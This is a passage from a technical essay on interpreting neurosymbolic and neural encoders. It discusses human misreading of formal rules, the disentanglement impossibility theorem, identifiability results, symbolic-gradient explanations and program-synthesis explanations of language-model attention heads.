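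Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants saw sets of STL constraints for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Their mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 50%. If the standard deviation describes differences between participants, the standard error of the mean is about 2.5 points, so the result gives no sign that reading the rules helped.

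According to MIT News, the team sees the result as a starting point for considering what the formal-logic community may be missing when it claims interpretability. In *STL*, a later paper with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) write that people in the earlier study failed to validate even simple robot behaviours, however the experimenters presented the specifications. They then tried to help people with active learning, in which learners work on the material themselves. Their subtitle describes STL as "Still Tricky Logic", even for people who show their work.

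Experience alone may not solve the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related language that engineers widely use to specify what systems should do. The participants included researchers as well as learners. The paper describes itself as the first study of users' misconceptions about this language, although other researchers had long relied on users understanding it.

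These results don't transfer directly to the mouse programs. Validating an STL rule requires a person to consider everything an agent could do under that rule, including behaviour they haven't thought of, but applying a mouse program to one path takes only arithmetic. A neuroscientist also knows far more about mice than a typical participant knows about an invented game.

But interpreting a class is closer to the harder task. "Class A means that the mice are close" is a claim about every path the program could receive, and a reader can easily overlook a case like the resident that runs in and then sits still. Given the STL results, we can't safely assume that people will notice such cases just because a rule is short and formal. Researchers could test this directly by showing experts the program and a set of new clips, including several for which the obvious reading and the real calculation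 give different classes, and asking them to predict the class of each. Nobody seems to have published this test for neurosymbolic encoders.

### Several programs for the same labels

A reader who understands a program may still not know why the algorithm found that one, because others can fit the data equally well. The Neurosymbolic Tutorial's *Notebook 2* trains 25 programs on short CalMS21 clips to distinguish "investigation" from everything else. The best uses the overlap between the two mice's bounding boxes and has a validation F1 of 0.68. Nine others have an F1 between 0.426 and 0.434, although they use features as different as body shape, sideways speed, head angle and the distance from the resident's nose to the intruder.

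The nine programs may agree because they learned almost nothing, in which case they are not nine rival explanations of investigation. Investigation makes up 27.6% of the labelled part of CalMS21. If its share of the tutorial's clips is similar, a program that labels every clip "investigation" has an F1 of 2 × 0.276 / 1.276 ≈ 0.43. The best program's F1 also falls to 0.57 on the test data. Before interpreting programs with similar scores, one should compare the classes they assign to each clip and check how the results differ from giving every clip the same label.

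Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, study ambiguity of this kind in programs that use a neural network to recognise images. In one of their examples, a user wants to count the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. The first digit is 3, the second could be 0 or 8, the third could be 6 or 9, and the fourth is 7. The user says the correct count is 2. If the second digit is 0, "count the digits above 5" and "count the digits below 4" both give 2, even though the rules have opposite meanings.

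Their tool, SmartLabel, keeps every program that could be correct, given the network's uncertainty, and asks the user questions that eliminate as many as possible. A question may be about the correct output for a new input or the identity of an unclear image. For example, if the user says that the second digit is 0, SmartLabel can discard "count the digits above 6 and below 9", which now gives the wrong answer, 1. SmartLabel stops asking when the remaining programs are observationally equivalent, meaning that no further answer could separate them. Across 112 tasks in image editing, arithmetic with handwritten digits and image search, it found the intended program in 98%, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods found it in at most 65%, partly because they discarded the right program whenever the network misrecognised an image.

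This approach needs a user who knows the right answer. An encoder trained on unlabelled paths has no intended program, so an expert can't say whether a resident that runs in and stops belongs in class A. If the expert chose a class anyway, that choice would be a label, and the method would no longer be unsupervised.

The idea is still useful for testing a reading. A reader's summary, such as "class A if the average distance is below 240 pixels", is itself a program. A computer can run it alongside the learned program and collect the paths where the two disagree. The expert can then watch those paths and decide whether to refine the summary. This requires no labels, because the learned program's output is known for every path.

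### Experts and video

Researchers who defend these programs can reasonably reply to the misreadings above that the people who will use a program choose its vocabulary and can check it against video. *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* defines interpretability relative to neuroscience experts, and the researchers added the filters and their output to Bento, software that these experts use to view recordings. The tutorial also plots features below an animation of the mice, so viewers can see how a distance or an angle changes as the animals move.

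A familiar vocabulary removes one obstacle, because an expert knows what nose-to-tail distance measures and can often tell when the tracking has gone wrong. Knowledge of mice is little help with the misreadings above, which came from multiplying brackets, blending branches and adding scores under the name "or", not from unfamiliar features.

Checking against video can reveal such errors if the expert watches the right clips. If a reading is wrong for 2% of paths, someone who watches 50 random clips has a 36% chance of seeing none of the exceptions (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Clips on which the summary and the program disagree would reveal the problem immediately. An expert can construct such cases from the program's text, as with the running resident, but only if the publication also includes the units, threshold and sharpness of every condition.

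## Entangled, correlated and unknown factors

An expert who reads a program correctly learns what it calculates. Without labels, however, the expert can't tell from the data alone whether that quantity is one of the factors that produced the recordings.

### Two codes for the same paths

Suppose that two factors produce the mouse paths, the distance between the animals (d) and the resident's speed (s). After rescaling, both follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One encoder outputs d and s. Another outputs

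$$u = \frac{d+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which rotates the plane of codes by 45 degrees. A path with d = 1 and s = 1 has the rotated code (1.41, 0). The new coordinates also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly bell-shaped variables, this makes them independent. If the second model's decoder first undoes the rotation, both models give every path the same probability. But a change in distance alone now changes both u and v, so neither coordinate deserves the name "distance".

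An ordinary VAE may still favour one of the two codes by accident, because its encoder usually gives each coordinate a separate standard deviation and can't express a correlation between them. Suppose a path determines distance to within 0.1 and speed to within 0.5. The encoder can represent this uncertainty exactly in the coordinates d and s, but only roughly in u and v. Using u and v therefore lowers the evidence lower bound by about 0.96 nats per path. The preference disappears if the two uncertainties are equal.

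### The impossibility theorem

Bell curves are a special case, because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions turn such factors into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, even though changing any one factor changes every new variable almost everywhere.

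One way to build such a function is to convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentiles to points on a bell curve, rotate those points, and reverse both conversions. For two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair (0.80, 0.60) becomes (0.78, 0.34) and (0.90, 0.60) becomes (0.86, 0.23), so changing only the first factor changes both new variables. The new variables are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a decoder that undoes the transformation generates the same data as before.

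A method that receives only the data can't distinguish between these descriptions, so whatever code it returns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with unlimited samples.

The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data sets, whereas real data may have structure that a method can exploit, and some models may happen to converge on the true factors. Such convergence requires assuming that training the models favours certain solutions and that, for the data in question, those solutions recover the true factors.

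Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. This is a reason to be cautious about the mouse programs, which come from three runs per setting.

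### What the language adds

The theorem doesn't cover the simulated paths, because their two planted factors, a horizontal and a vertical push, are coin flips, which have no density. But a similar ambiguity remains. The four classes are equally common, and the pushes match in two of them: right and up, and left and down. Whether the pushes match is therefore also a fair coin flip, independent of the horizontal push, and together these two factors identify the four classes just as the original two do. Apart from swapping or relabelling the coins, there are three such descriptions: horizontal and vertical, horizontal and matched, or vertical and matched.

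The DSL in the original simulation offered only ready-made thresholds on the final horizontal and vertical positions. It could not express "matched", so only one description remained. Restricting the DSL in this way supplies the assumption about models that the theorem requires.

The ambiguity returns in a richer language. The general grammar of Zhan and colleagues allows programs that multiply two affine functions, as the mouse program does with speed and distance. If x and y are the positions, the product (x − 10) × (y − 10) is positive when the point is right of and above the centre or left of and below it, so a threshold on the product detects matched flips. In this grammar, only the preference for shorter programs favours the planted description.

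The assumption about the data comes from the expert, who has to supply features in which the true factors are simple. With a second expert's features, the program for the mice added the overlap of the animals' bounding boxes to the resident's axis ratio, and used neither speed nor nose-to-tail distance. The axis ratio measures the shape of an ellipse fitted to the resident's body. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the two programs are related, because each has one feature that correlates with interaction and one that correlates with the resident's speed, as mice stretch out when they run. The paper doesn't compare the classes that the two programs assign to each path, which would show how similar the divisions are.

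### Forces along the diagonals

Now suppose the two forces act along the diagonals, still with a strength of 0.4 each. A "rising" coin pushes the point up and to the right or down and to the left. A "falling" coin pushes it down and to the right or up and to the left. The net push is 0.57 to the right, left, up or down.

The language still contains only thresholds on final horizontal and vertical position. If the net push is to the right or left, the horizontal threshold detects it almost every time. If the net push is up or down, the point's own velocity and the jitter determine which side of the threshold it reaches, so it lands on either side at random. The threshold therefore predicts the rising flip correctly for half of the paths plus half of the rest, or 75%, and the same is true for the falling flip. It contains only 0.19 bits of information about either flip, while a fair coin flip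 contains one bit (0.69 nats).

Adding the vertical threshold leads to an odd result:

| Program classes | Possible net pushes | Rising flip | Falling flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| right and high | right, up | up and right | unknown |
| left and low | left, down | down and left | unknown |
| right and low | right, down | unknown | down and right |
| left and high | left, up | unknown | up and left |

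In every row, the programs determine one flip and leave the other at 50:50, so they recover one of the two bits. Which coin that bit describes depends on where the path ends.

The printed programs would be identical to those from the original experiment, and they would still separate the four corners in a plot coloured by final position. A probe that predicts the actual flips would reveal the failure. Clusters in the neural remainder might also reveal it, because the remainder would need to encode whether a path that ended right and high had been pushed to the right or upwards.

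An affine function of both coordinates would solve the problem. This data set is the original one rotated by 45 degrees, so the threshold x + y > 20 recovers the rising flip with the same 1.4% error that the horizontal threshold had on the original data. But real factors may combine features in ways that no rotation simplifies, and an expert who chose the features separately may not have thought to include the combination.

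### Coins that usually agree

If the flips in the example of horizontal and vertical forces instead match for 90% of paths, knowing the horizontal flip provides 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits of information about the vertical one, where H(0.1) = 0.47 bits is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side 10% of the time. A perfect program for the horizontal flip therefore contains just over half of the information about the vertical flip, even though its text doesn't mention it.

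The neural remainder has to supply the missing 0.47 bits, and the most readable way is to store the vertical flip itself. But the adversary that training uses to separate the remainder from the program could then predict the program's class with 90% accuracy. The adversary's error would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and training would penalize the encoder by the difference. For a force this large, the improvement in reconstruction should outweigh the penalty. But the encoder might do better to discard a subtler factor, such as a slight change in a mouse's posture.

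The encoder can also avoid the penalty without losing information by storing whether the flips match. They match for 90% of paths whether the horizontal push is right or left, so this doesn't help the adversary predict the push, but the decoder can combine it with the program's class to recover the vertical flip. In a continuous code, a coordinate could store vertical velocity for paths pushed right and its negative for paths pushed left. Traversing that coordinate would then move the point up in one class and down in the other.

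Even without an adversary, a standard VAE's prior creates the same pressure because it treats the coordinates as independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated, a disentangled code can't reach the best possible likelihood under such a prior, so training favors an entangled one. With the coins, a code that stores the horizontal and vertical flips in separate coordinates falls short by 0.53 bits per path, however well the prior fits each flip separately, while a code that stores the horizontal flip and "matched" loses nothing.

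Correlation can also distort the program. A threshold on x + y predicts each flip with 95% accuracy, because it is almost always right about both when they match and no better than chance on each when they differ. The threshold on x predicts the horizontal flip with 98.6% accuracy and the vertical flip with 88.9%, an average of just under 94%. So if the language allows the sum, a program that describes neither force can predict the two flips slightly better on average than one that describes a single force correctly.

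*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that minimising the mutual information between parts of a code fails for correlated factors even with full supervision, because no code can store correlated factors in independent parts. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. For the coins, this would mean testing the remainder among paths with the same vertical flip. Within such a group, a remainder that stores the vertical flip gives no further information about the horizontal flip, so it isn't penalised. But forming the groups requires knowing each path's vertical flip, which an encoder trained on unlabelled paths isn't given.

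### A factor outside the language

Suppose the language contains only horizontal features and the flips are independent again. After the algorithm has learned the horizontal flip, the network that starts the next round can still find the vertical flip, because it receives the whole path. No program in the language can then predict the network's class better than chance.

The search nevertheless keeps the candidate with the lowest error, even if it classifies only 50.3% of the paths correctly. Training then adjusts the chosen program to make it useful in some other way. The capacity target requires confident classes and the adversary rewards equally common ones, so the result might be "starting position to the right of 10". This program puts half the paths in each class and looks as definite as a correct one.

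The algorithm measures how accurately each candidate imitates the network, but it uses this accuracy only to rank candidates. Publishing the best candidate's accuracy for each round would help readers see when a language had failed to express what the network learned.

Even this warning can fail if the factors are correlated. If the horizontal and vertical flips match 90% of the time, a threshold on average horizontal position predicts the vertical flip with 88% accuracy. The search might accept that threshold as a fairly good description of the class, although the language contains nothing about vertical movement. In the mouse recordings, nose-to-tail distance could stand in for a scent or sound that changes how the animals behave at close range. Checking against human labels wouldn't reveal the substitution if the annotators also judged by distance.

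### Extra information about each recording

Factors are identifiable if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes such as relabelling. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives two ways to achieve this. One can restrict the function that turns factors into data, for instance to linear functions, or add constraints on how the factors are distributed. (ICA stands for independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent factors from mixtures of them.)

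A successful version of the second approach uses an auxiliary variable, an extra piece of information that comes with each example, and assumes that the factors are independent among examples that share its value. Suppose an experimenter knows which mice received a drug that raises the variance of distance from 1 to 9 but doesn't affect speed. Among untreated mice, the rotated coordinates u and v are still independent. Among treated mice, each has a variance of 5 and their covariance is (1 − 9)/2 = −4, which gives a correlation of −0.8. The rotated code violates the assumption in this group, while d and s satisfy it in both groups.

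If the drug had raised both variances to 9, the rotated code would pass in both groups. The theorems for this approach therefore require the auxiliary variable to change the factors' distributions in sufficiently diverse ways.

Recordings of behaviour already contain several possible auxiliary variables. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) list the time index and the history of the series as examples. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs with a randomised auxiliary variable. The VAE version instead makes the prior for the code depend on the auxiliary variable. The neurosymbolic encoder has a fixed 50:50 prior for the class, but these probabilities could vary with the treatment or the time since the intruder arrived.

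How much such a theorem helps with naming depends on which changes it leaves open. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes one result as recovering the factors up to a linear transformation. That permits the 45-degree rotation, so the result can't justify calling a coordinate "distance". Stronger results leave open only the order of the coordinates and a separate rescaling of each one. A threshold on a rescaled coordinate still divides the paths the same way, although its value may no longer be in pixels.

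These guarantees also assume unlimited data. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), neither the contrastive method nor the VAE version has a guarantee for finite samples, so their users don't know how many recordings they need.

### Sharp edges in the density

In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proved a result that requires neither auxiliary information nor independent factors, but recovers only a quantised version of each factor. Quantising a factor replaces its value with the number of thresholds it has reached. With thresholds of 0.5 and 2, for example, any value of at least 0.5 but below 2 becomes 1. A thresholding program quantises its score in the same way, using a single threshold.

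The theorem takes its thresholds from the data. It assumes that:

- the function from factors to data is a diffeomorphism, meaning that it is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- the region that the factors occupy is in one piece;
- the factors' probability density jumps at one or more values of each factor, whatever the values of the other factors, and nowhere else;
- the resulting edges form a grid with a backbone, a set of one edge per factor that meet at a point and each cross all the edges belonging to the other factors.

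A diffeomorphism can bend these edges but can't erase them. It divides the density at each point by a factor that varies smoothly, so the densities just on either side of an edge change by the same factor. If the density triples across an edge, it still triples there after the transformation. Edges therefore rule out some of the transformations that would leave a bell curve unchanged. Rotating the bell curve moves codes along circles of equal density, which preserves the overall distribution, but if a sharp edge crossed those circles, the rotation would move the edge and change the distribution.

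The theorem applies to any encoder that is a diffeomorphism and straightens the edges into a grid parallel to its axes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues first show that each edge in the true grid corresponds to one in the learned grid, then that edges belonging to the same factor stay together, and finally that each factor's edges either keep their order or reverse it entirely. The encoder therefore places each example in the correct cell, apart from the order and direction of the axes, but its code can still mix the factors within a cell.

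This result allows correlated factors, such as the coins that usually agree, but the simulated paths don't meet its conditions. Their total velocities lie in four circles that touch at single points, so the region inside them isn't in one piece. A smooth function could swap the upper and lower circles for paths pushed left and leave the other two circles in place. If all four classes are equally common, this swap doesn't change the density, but it turns the vertical flip into "matched". Requiring the region to be in one piece excludes such swaps.

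The theorem suggests a way to check whether a threshold in the mouse programs marks a natural boundary. The program that combines speed and distance divides steadily moving pairs at about 240 pixels. If the density of distance changes sharply near that value at every speed, the threshold coincides with an edge in the data. If not, the threshold may be where a two-way split helps the decoder most, or adversarial training may have shifted it to make the classes more equal. Histograms of distance for slow, medium and fast residents would be enough for a first check.

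Such edges appear in some real data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found signs of a grid in the radii of exoplanets and the magnitudes of their stars, and also in motion-capture recordings. As an example of how edges could arise, they note that people usually stand or lie down and seldom lean at 45 degrees. But the theorem requires true jumps in density, and real samples can show only steep changes. Their experiment also covers only linear mixing, where their method recovered correlated factors that standard linear ICA left rotated and sheared.

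### From the theorem to a training method

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into Cliff, a training penalty for nonlinear encoders. Cliff estimates the density of each coordinate and of each pair of coordinates by placing a small bell curve on every encoded example. One part of the penalty favors densities whose slope is concentrated at a few steep places. Another favors encoders that keep the steep places in one coordinate fixed as the other coordinate in the pair changes. The last part keeps the codes from collapsing onto a few points.

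The table below gives the results with their standard errors. The score measures the correlation between the true factors and the recovered coordinates for the first two data sets, and disentanglement for Shapes3D. A perfect score is 100.

| Data | Cliff | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial factors with sharp edges | 94.1 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| Images of two balls, positions with sharp edges | 71.1 ± 3.0 | 60.5 ± 5.6 |
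| Shapes3D, images of simple objects | 80.3 ± 2.6 | 70.6 ± 4.8 |

Cliff scores highest in every test, but only by about twice the standard error of the difference. In the first two tests, the experimenters also built the required edges into the factors. In Shapes3D, the factors take evenly spaced values, and they rely on a wide enough bell curve to produce suitable edges.

For Shapes3D, they also used the disentanglement score, which requires the true factors, to choose among training settings and random seeds. The experiment thus shows that training without labels can produce a well-disentangled encoder, but not that a user without labels could pick it out. Locatello and colleagues had identified this selection problem seven years earlier.

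Neither the theorem nor the method gives names to the recovered coordinates, which are still the output of a neural network. A DSL provides names but no comparable guarantee. A theorem that provided one would have to assume that the language can express the true factors and that no other programs of similar length explain the data equally well. The product that detects matched flips shows that even a fairly small language can easily violate the second assumption.

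### Languages that learn their own operations

A fixed language can't describe a factor that its designers left out, so some researchers let the system learn the language as well. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* presents the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), whose vocabulary of 512 tokens starts with no meaning. One network takes examples of a program's inputs and outputs and produces a sequence of tokens. A second network applies those tokens one at a time to a new input. A penalty on the number of distinct tokens encourages the system to reuse them.

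In one experiment, the training programs shifted a list to the left by one to five places. The system learned to use token 231 for a shift of one place and token 476 for a shift of two. After training, it solved a shift of eight places with four copies of 231 and two of 476. On unseen shifts of six to ten places, it reached 99% accuracy with gradient search, while the alternatives reached at most 3%. In another test, it had to combine operations that had appeared only separately in training, and it reached 91% accuracy, against at most 29% for the alternatives.

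A reader can understand 231 only because the researchers knew the true programs and could match the tokens to them. Without that knowledge, a reader could still run a token on a list of ten different numbers and see where each number goes. The system helps by producing an intermediate list after every token. But a neural network applies the token, so the token may behave differently on another list. With mouse paths, the operation would also be much harder to recognise, because nobody has a list of correct programs for comparison.

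Written tokens such as "231 476" may be at best a close approximation of the program the system runs. The final calculation still uses the blends of tokens from the search, because switching to pure tokens could change the result.

The system also lacks the conditional branches and adjustable operations, such as a general "greater than k" for thresholds, that the mouse programs rely on. Its experiments use lists of symbols, where each operation has an exact result. They show that a system can learn reusable operations from examples, but don't test whether people can interpret operations learned from noisy recordings.

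### Names suggested by language models

Language models can also extend a vocabulary by generating new features. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* already uses them to propose changes to programs. For the mice, a language model might generate a feature called "chasing", with code that multiplies the resident's speed by how directly it heads towards the intruder. Unlike token 231, this feature would have a name and a readable formula.

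A feature's name describes what it is supposed to measure, but its formula may measure something else. If the intruder is next to the food, a hungry resident that runs to the food also gets a high score for chasing. Someone who reads only the name would misunderstand the class, even though every part of the program is in plain English.

Researchers could test whether the name fits the formula by having experts label clips for chasing without seeing the formula's scores, including clips that score high for an unrelated reason.

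A language model is most likely to help with factors that people have already described but the expert forgot to include. For a factor that nobody has described, it would have to invent a term or borrow a familiar one. An invented term needs the same tests on example clips as a numbered token, and a borrowed term can make an unfamiliar behaviour look like one the reader knows.

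## Programs and formulas fitted to trained networks, and tests by intervention

A program built into an encoder doesn't explain a network that someone already has. For that, a researcher needs a post-hoc explanation.

Fitting such an explanation is hard because a neuron may track a simple quantity on a nonlinear scale. Suppose one latent coordinate of an ordinary VAE rises with the distance between two mice but levels off beyond 200 pixels. A program that reproduces the coordinate's values must also reproduce the levelling-off, so it may be much more complicated than one that only computes the distance.

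### Matching directions instead of values

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, avoid this problem by looking at a neuron's gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes as each input changes. They write the neuron as f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a readable formula and φ is an unknown rescaling that always rises or always falls. By the chain rule,

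$$\nabla f(x) = \varphi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

At any given input, φ′ is a single number, so it can scale or reverse the gradient but can't otherwise change its direction. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the scaling, which makes it possible to search for g without knowing φ.

For example, a neuron might compute tanh(x² + y²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At the point (0.6, 0.8), its output is 0.76 and its gradient is (0.50, 0.67). The formula x² + y² has the value 1 and the gradient (1.2, 1.6) there. The values differ, but both gradients have the direction (0.6, 0.8), and their directions also match at every other point. The gradient of x² + 2y² has the direction (0.35, 0.94) at this point, so the search can reject that formula.

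The search uses a genetic algorithm that scores each formula by the average squared difference between its gradient directions and the neuron's. It returns a list of formulas, from short, inaccurate ones to longer, more accurate ones.

Because the method ignores the gradient's scale, it can't distinguish √(x² + y²) from x² + y², whose gradients have the same directions. It can show that the neuron tracks distance from the origin, but not whether it tracks the distance or its square. The method also doesn't recover thresholds. Wetzel (2024), who introduced it in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, considers this a minor problem because fitting a threshold to a known formula involves only one variable. For a program that thresholds a score, one would recover the score first and then the threshold.

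Saturation is a more practical difficulty. At (3, 4), the neuron in the example computes tanh(25), which an ordinary computer rounds to exactly 1, so the calculated gradient is zero and has no direction. Wetzel recommends removing saturating functions from the neuron under study and avoiding them in hidden layers, but the second recommendation doesn't help someone whose network already has them there.

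Wetzel also offers a proof of the converse, that f must be a rescaling of g if their gradients have the same direction everywhere. The proof assumes that the data fill a closed, bounded region without holes, but this isn't quite enough. For example, in a U-shaped region, g could be the height, and f could equal the height everywhere except near the top of the right arm, where it rises faster. Both gradients would point straight up throughout, but f would have different values at the same height near the tops of the two arms, so no single rescaling would turn g into f. The conclusion does hold if any two points with equal g can be joined by a path along which g stays constant.

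### Twelve formulas with known answers

Patel and Wetzel tested the method on Siamese networks. Each training step uses three examples, two of which match, and moves the codes of those two closer together and the code of the third further away. If the matching examples are two moments in the motion of one particle, for instance, a good code contains something that stays constant during the motion, such as energy. Each network's code had only one neuron.

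The table lists five of the twelve experiments.

| Data | What matching examples share | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrices | Trace (sum of the diagonal) | (A₁₁ + A₂₂) / −0.878 |
| 2 × 2 matrices with equal traces | Determinant | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Particle with potential energy x²/2 + x⁴/4 | Total energy | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Particle orbiting a centre | Angular momentum | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
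| Events in special relativity | Spacetime interval | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

The formula in the table is almost exactly twice the energy of the first particle, which is v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4. The determinant comes out with its sign reversed, which the method allows. Patel and Wetzel had to give every matrix the same trace to find the determinant, because the network otherwise tended to learn the trace.

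They report success in all twelve experiments, but in each case they chose the formula on the list that most resembled the known answer. The experiments therefore show that the correct formula was on the list, but not that a scientist who didn't know the answer would have picked it. They note that the correct formula often appears where the error drops most steeply. In one of Wetzel's experiments, though, it was on a very flat part of the curve, where this rule doesn't help.

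The networks also had at most 16 inputs, while a mouse path has 588. Wetzel notes that any suitable family of differentiable functions can replace the formulas, so a DSL with features such as distance and speed could be used. A gradient would still include the effect of moving one mouse's nose while its head stays still. Real recordings contain hardly any such changes, so training barely constrains the network's response to them. A good program could therefore score badly because of them.

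### A formula for a mixture

If a neuron mixes two factors, the method returns a formula for the mixture. In section 6's example of a rotated code, one coordinate is (d + s)/√2, where d is the distance between the mice and s is the resident's speed. Its gradient weights d and s equally, so the search should return d + s. This describes the neuron correctly, but a biologist may not recognise "distance plus speed" as one property of behaviour.

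Wetzel trained a network to separate two classes of points. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to classify the data. A formula search run directly on the class labels returned x₁x₂. A gradient method applied to the trained network returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's output correlated strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product.

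Both formulas fit the labels, but they classify some new points differently. Suppose the network's threshold on the sum is 2. With x₁x₂ = 1.2 and x₃x₄ = 0.5, the sum is 1.7, so the network assigns the lower class, while the rule based on x₁x₂ alone assigns the upper one. The training data contained no points with one product high and the other low, so checking the rule on those data could not reveal the mistake.

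### Python programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) extends post-hoc explanation to language models. These models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use components called attention heads to move information between them. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it takes information from. Hayes, Li and Andreas looked for Python programs that predict these weights from the text alone.

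Hayes and colleagues gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of each head's strongest weights on simple children's stories and asked it to write a program that reproduced them. They then gave it the program's best and worst predictions and had it revise the program once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. For each head, they then picked the best-scoring of all the programs, even if the language model had written it for a different head.

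Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a program's attention weights match a head's. It is the sum of the smaller weight at each position divided by the sum of the larger weight at each position. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program puts all its weight on the first, the IoU is 0.7/1.3 = 0.54. The mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was the hardest model to fit.

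For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was not the one written for that head. Many of the good programs are generic, and a large share of GPT-2's heads match programs that attend mainly to the first token. Such a program describes where a head attends but doesn't suggest that the head has an interesting function.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. In the best case they report, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by an average of 16%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, performance did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

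That second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-2 answered the questions about equally well when the same heads were deleted, until roughly half of them were gone. TinyLlama did so until about a third were gone. For GPT-2, then, the questions provide no evidence for the programs in the range where performance held up. Perplexity provides better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested, though in TinyLlama this was true only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Programs from the wrong category did far more damage than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.

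Each question set had 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss could go unnoticed. The programs also replace only the attention weights. The network still computes what information each head takes from the chosen tokens, and the Python code doesn't describe that computation.

### An equation in place of the representation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced much more of a network, but with an equation instead of a program. They started by observing that a sentence's meaning depends on which word is in which position. Adding one vector per word can't represent this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

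Their equation pairs each element, called a filler, with a position, called a role:

$$\text{representation} = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r. In a toy version, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list C, A becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while A, C becomes (1, 3). The matrix W stretches and rotates the result, and the vector b shifts it, to match the network's coordinates.

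The researchers choose the possible roles, and training sets the vectors, W and b so that the equation reproduces the network's internal vectors as closely as possible. They then feed the equation's output into the rest of the network and check whether the network's answer is still right.

For ten small recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, an equation that defined each letter's role by its position from both ends preserved at least 99.98% of the answers. Roles based only on position from the left worked poorly, so the method doesn't succeed with every plausible choice of roles.

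The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of each problem at all 25 layers. The best equations used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and gave every token information about the tokens before it. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

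They also tested whether they could edit one part of a representation. The model answers −14 to the problem −2 + 3 × −4. To change the 3 into an 8, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" from the model's own representation and added the vector for "8 in this position". If the model uses the structure in the equation, it should now answer −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time.

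Other edits moved an element instead of replacing it. For instance, one edit changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that the model treated the economists as the polite ones. Moving an adjective succeeded in 98.0% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Editing only the vector of the token concerned usually worked almost as well for replacements, but much worse for moves. The model apparently stores an element's identity mostly in one token's vector, but spreads its position over the vectors of many tokens.

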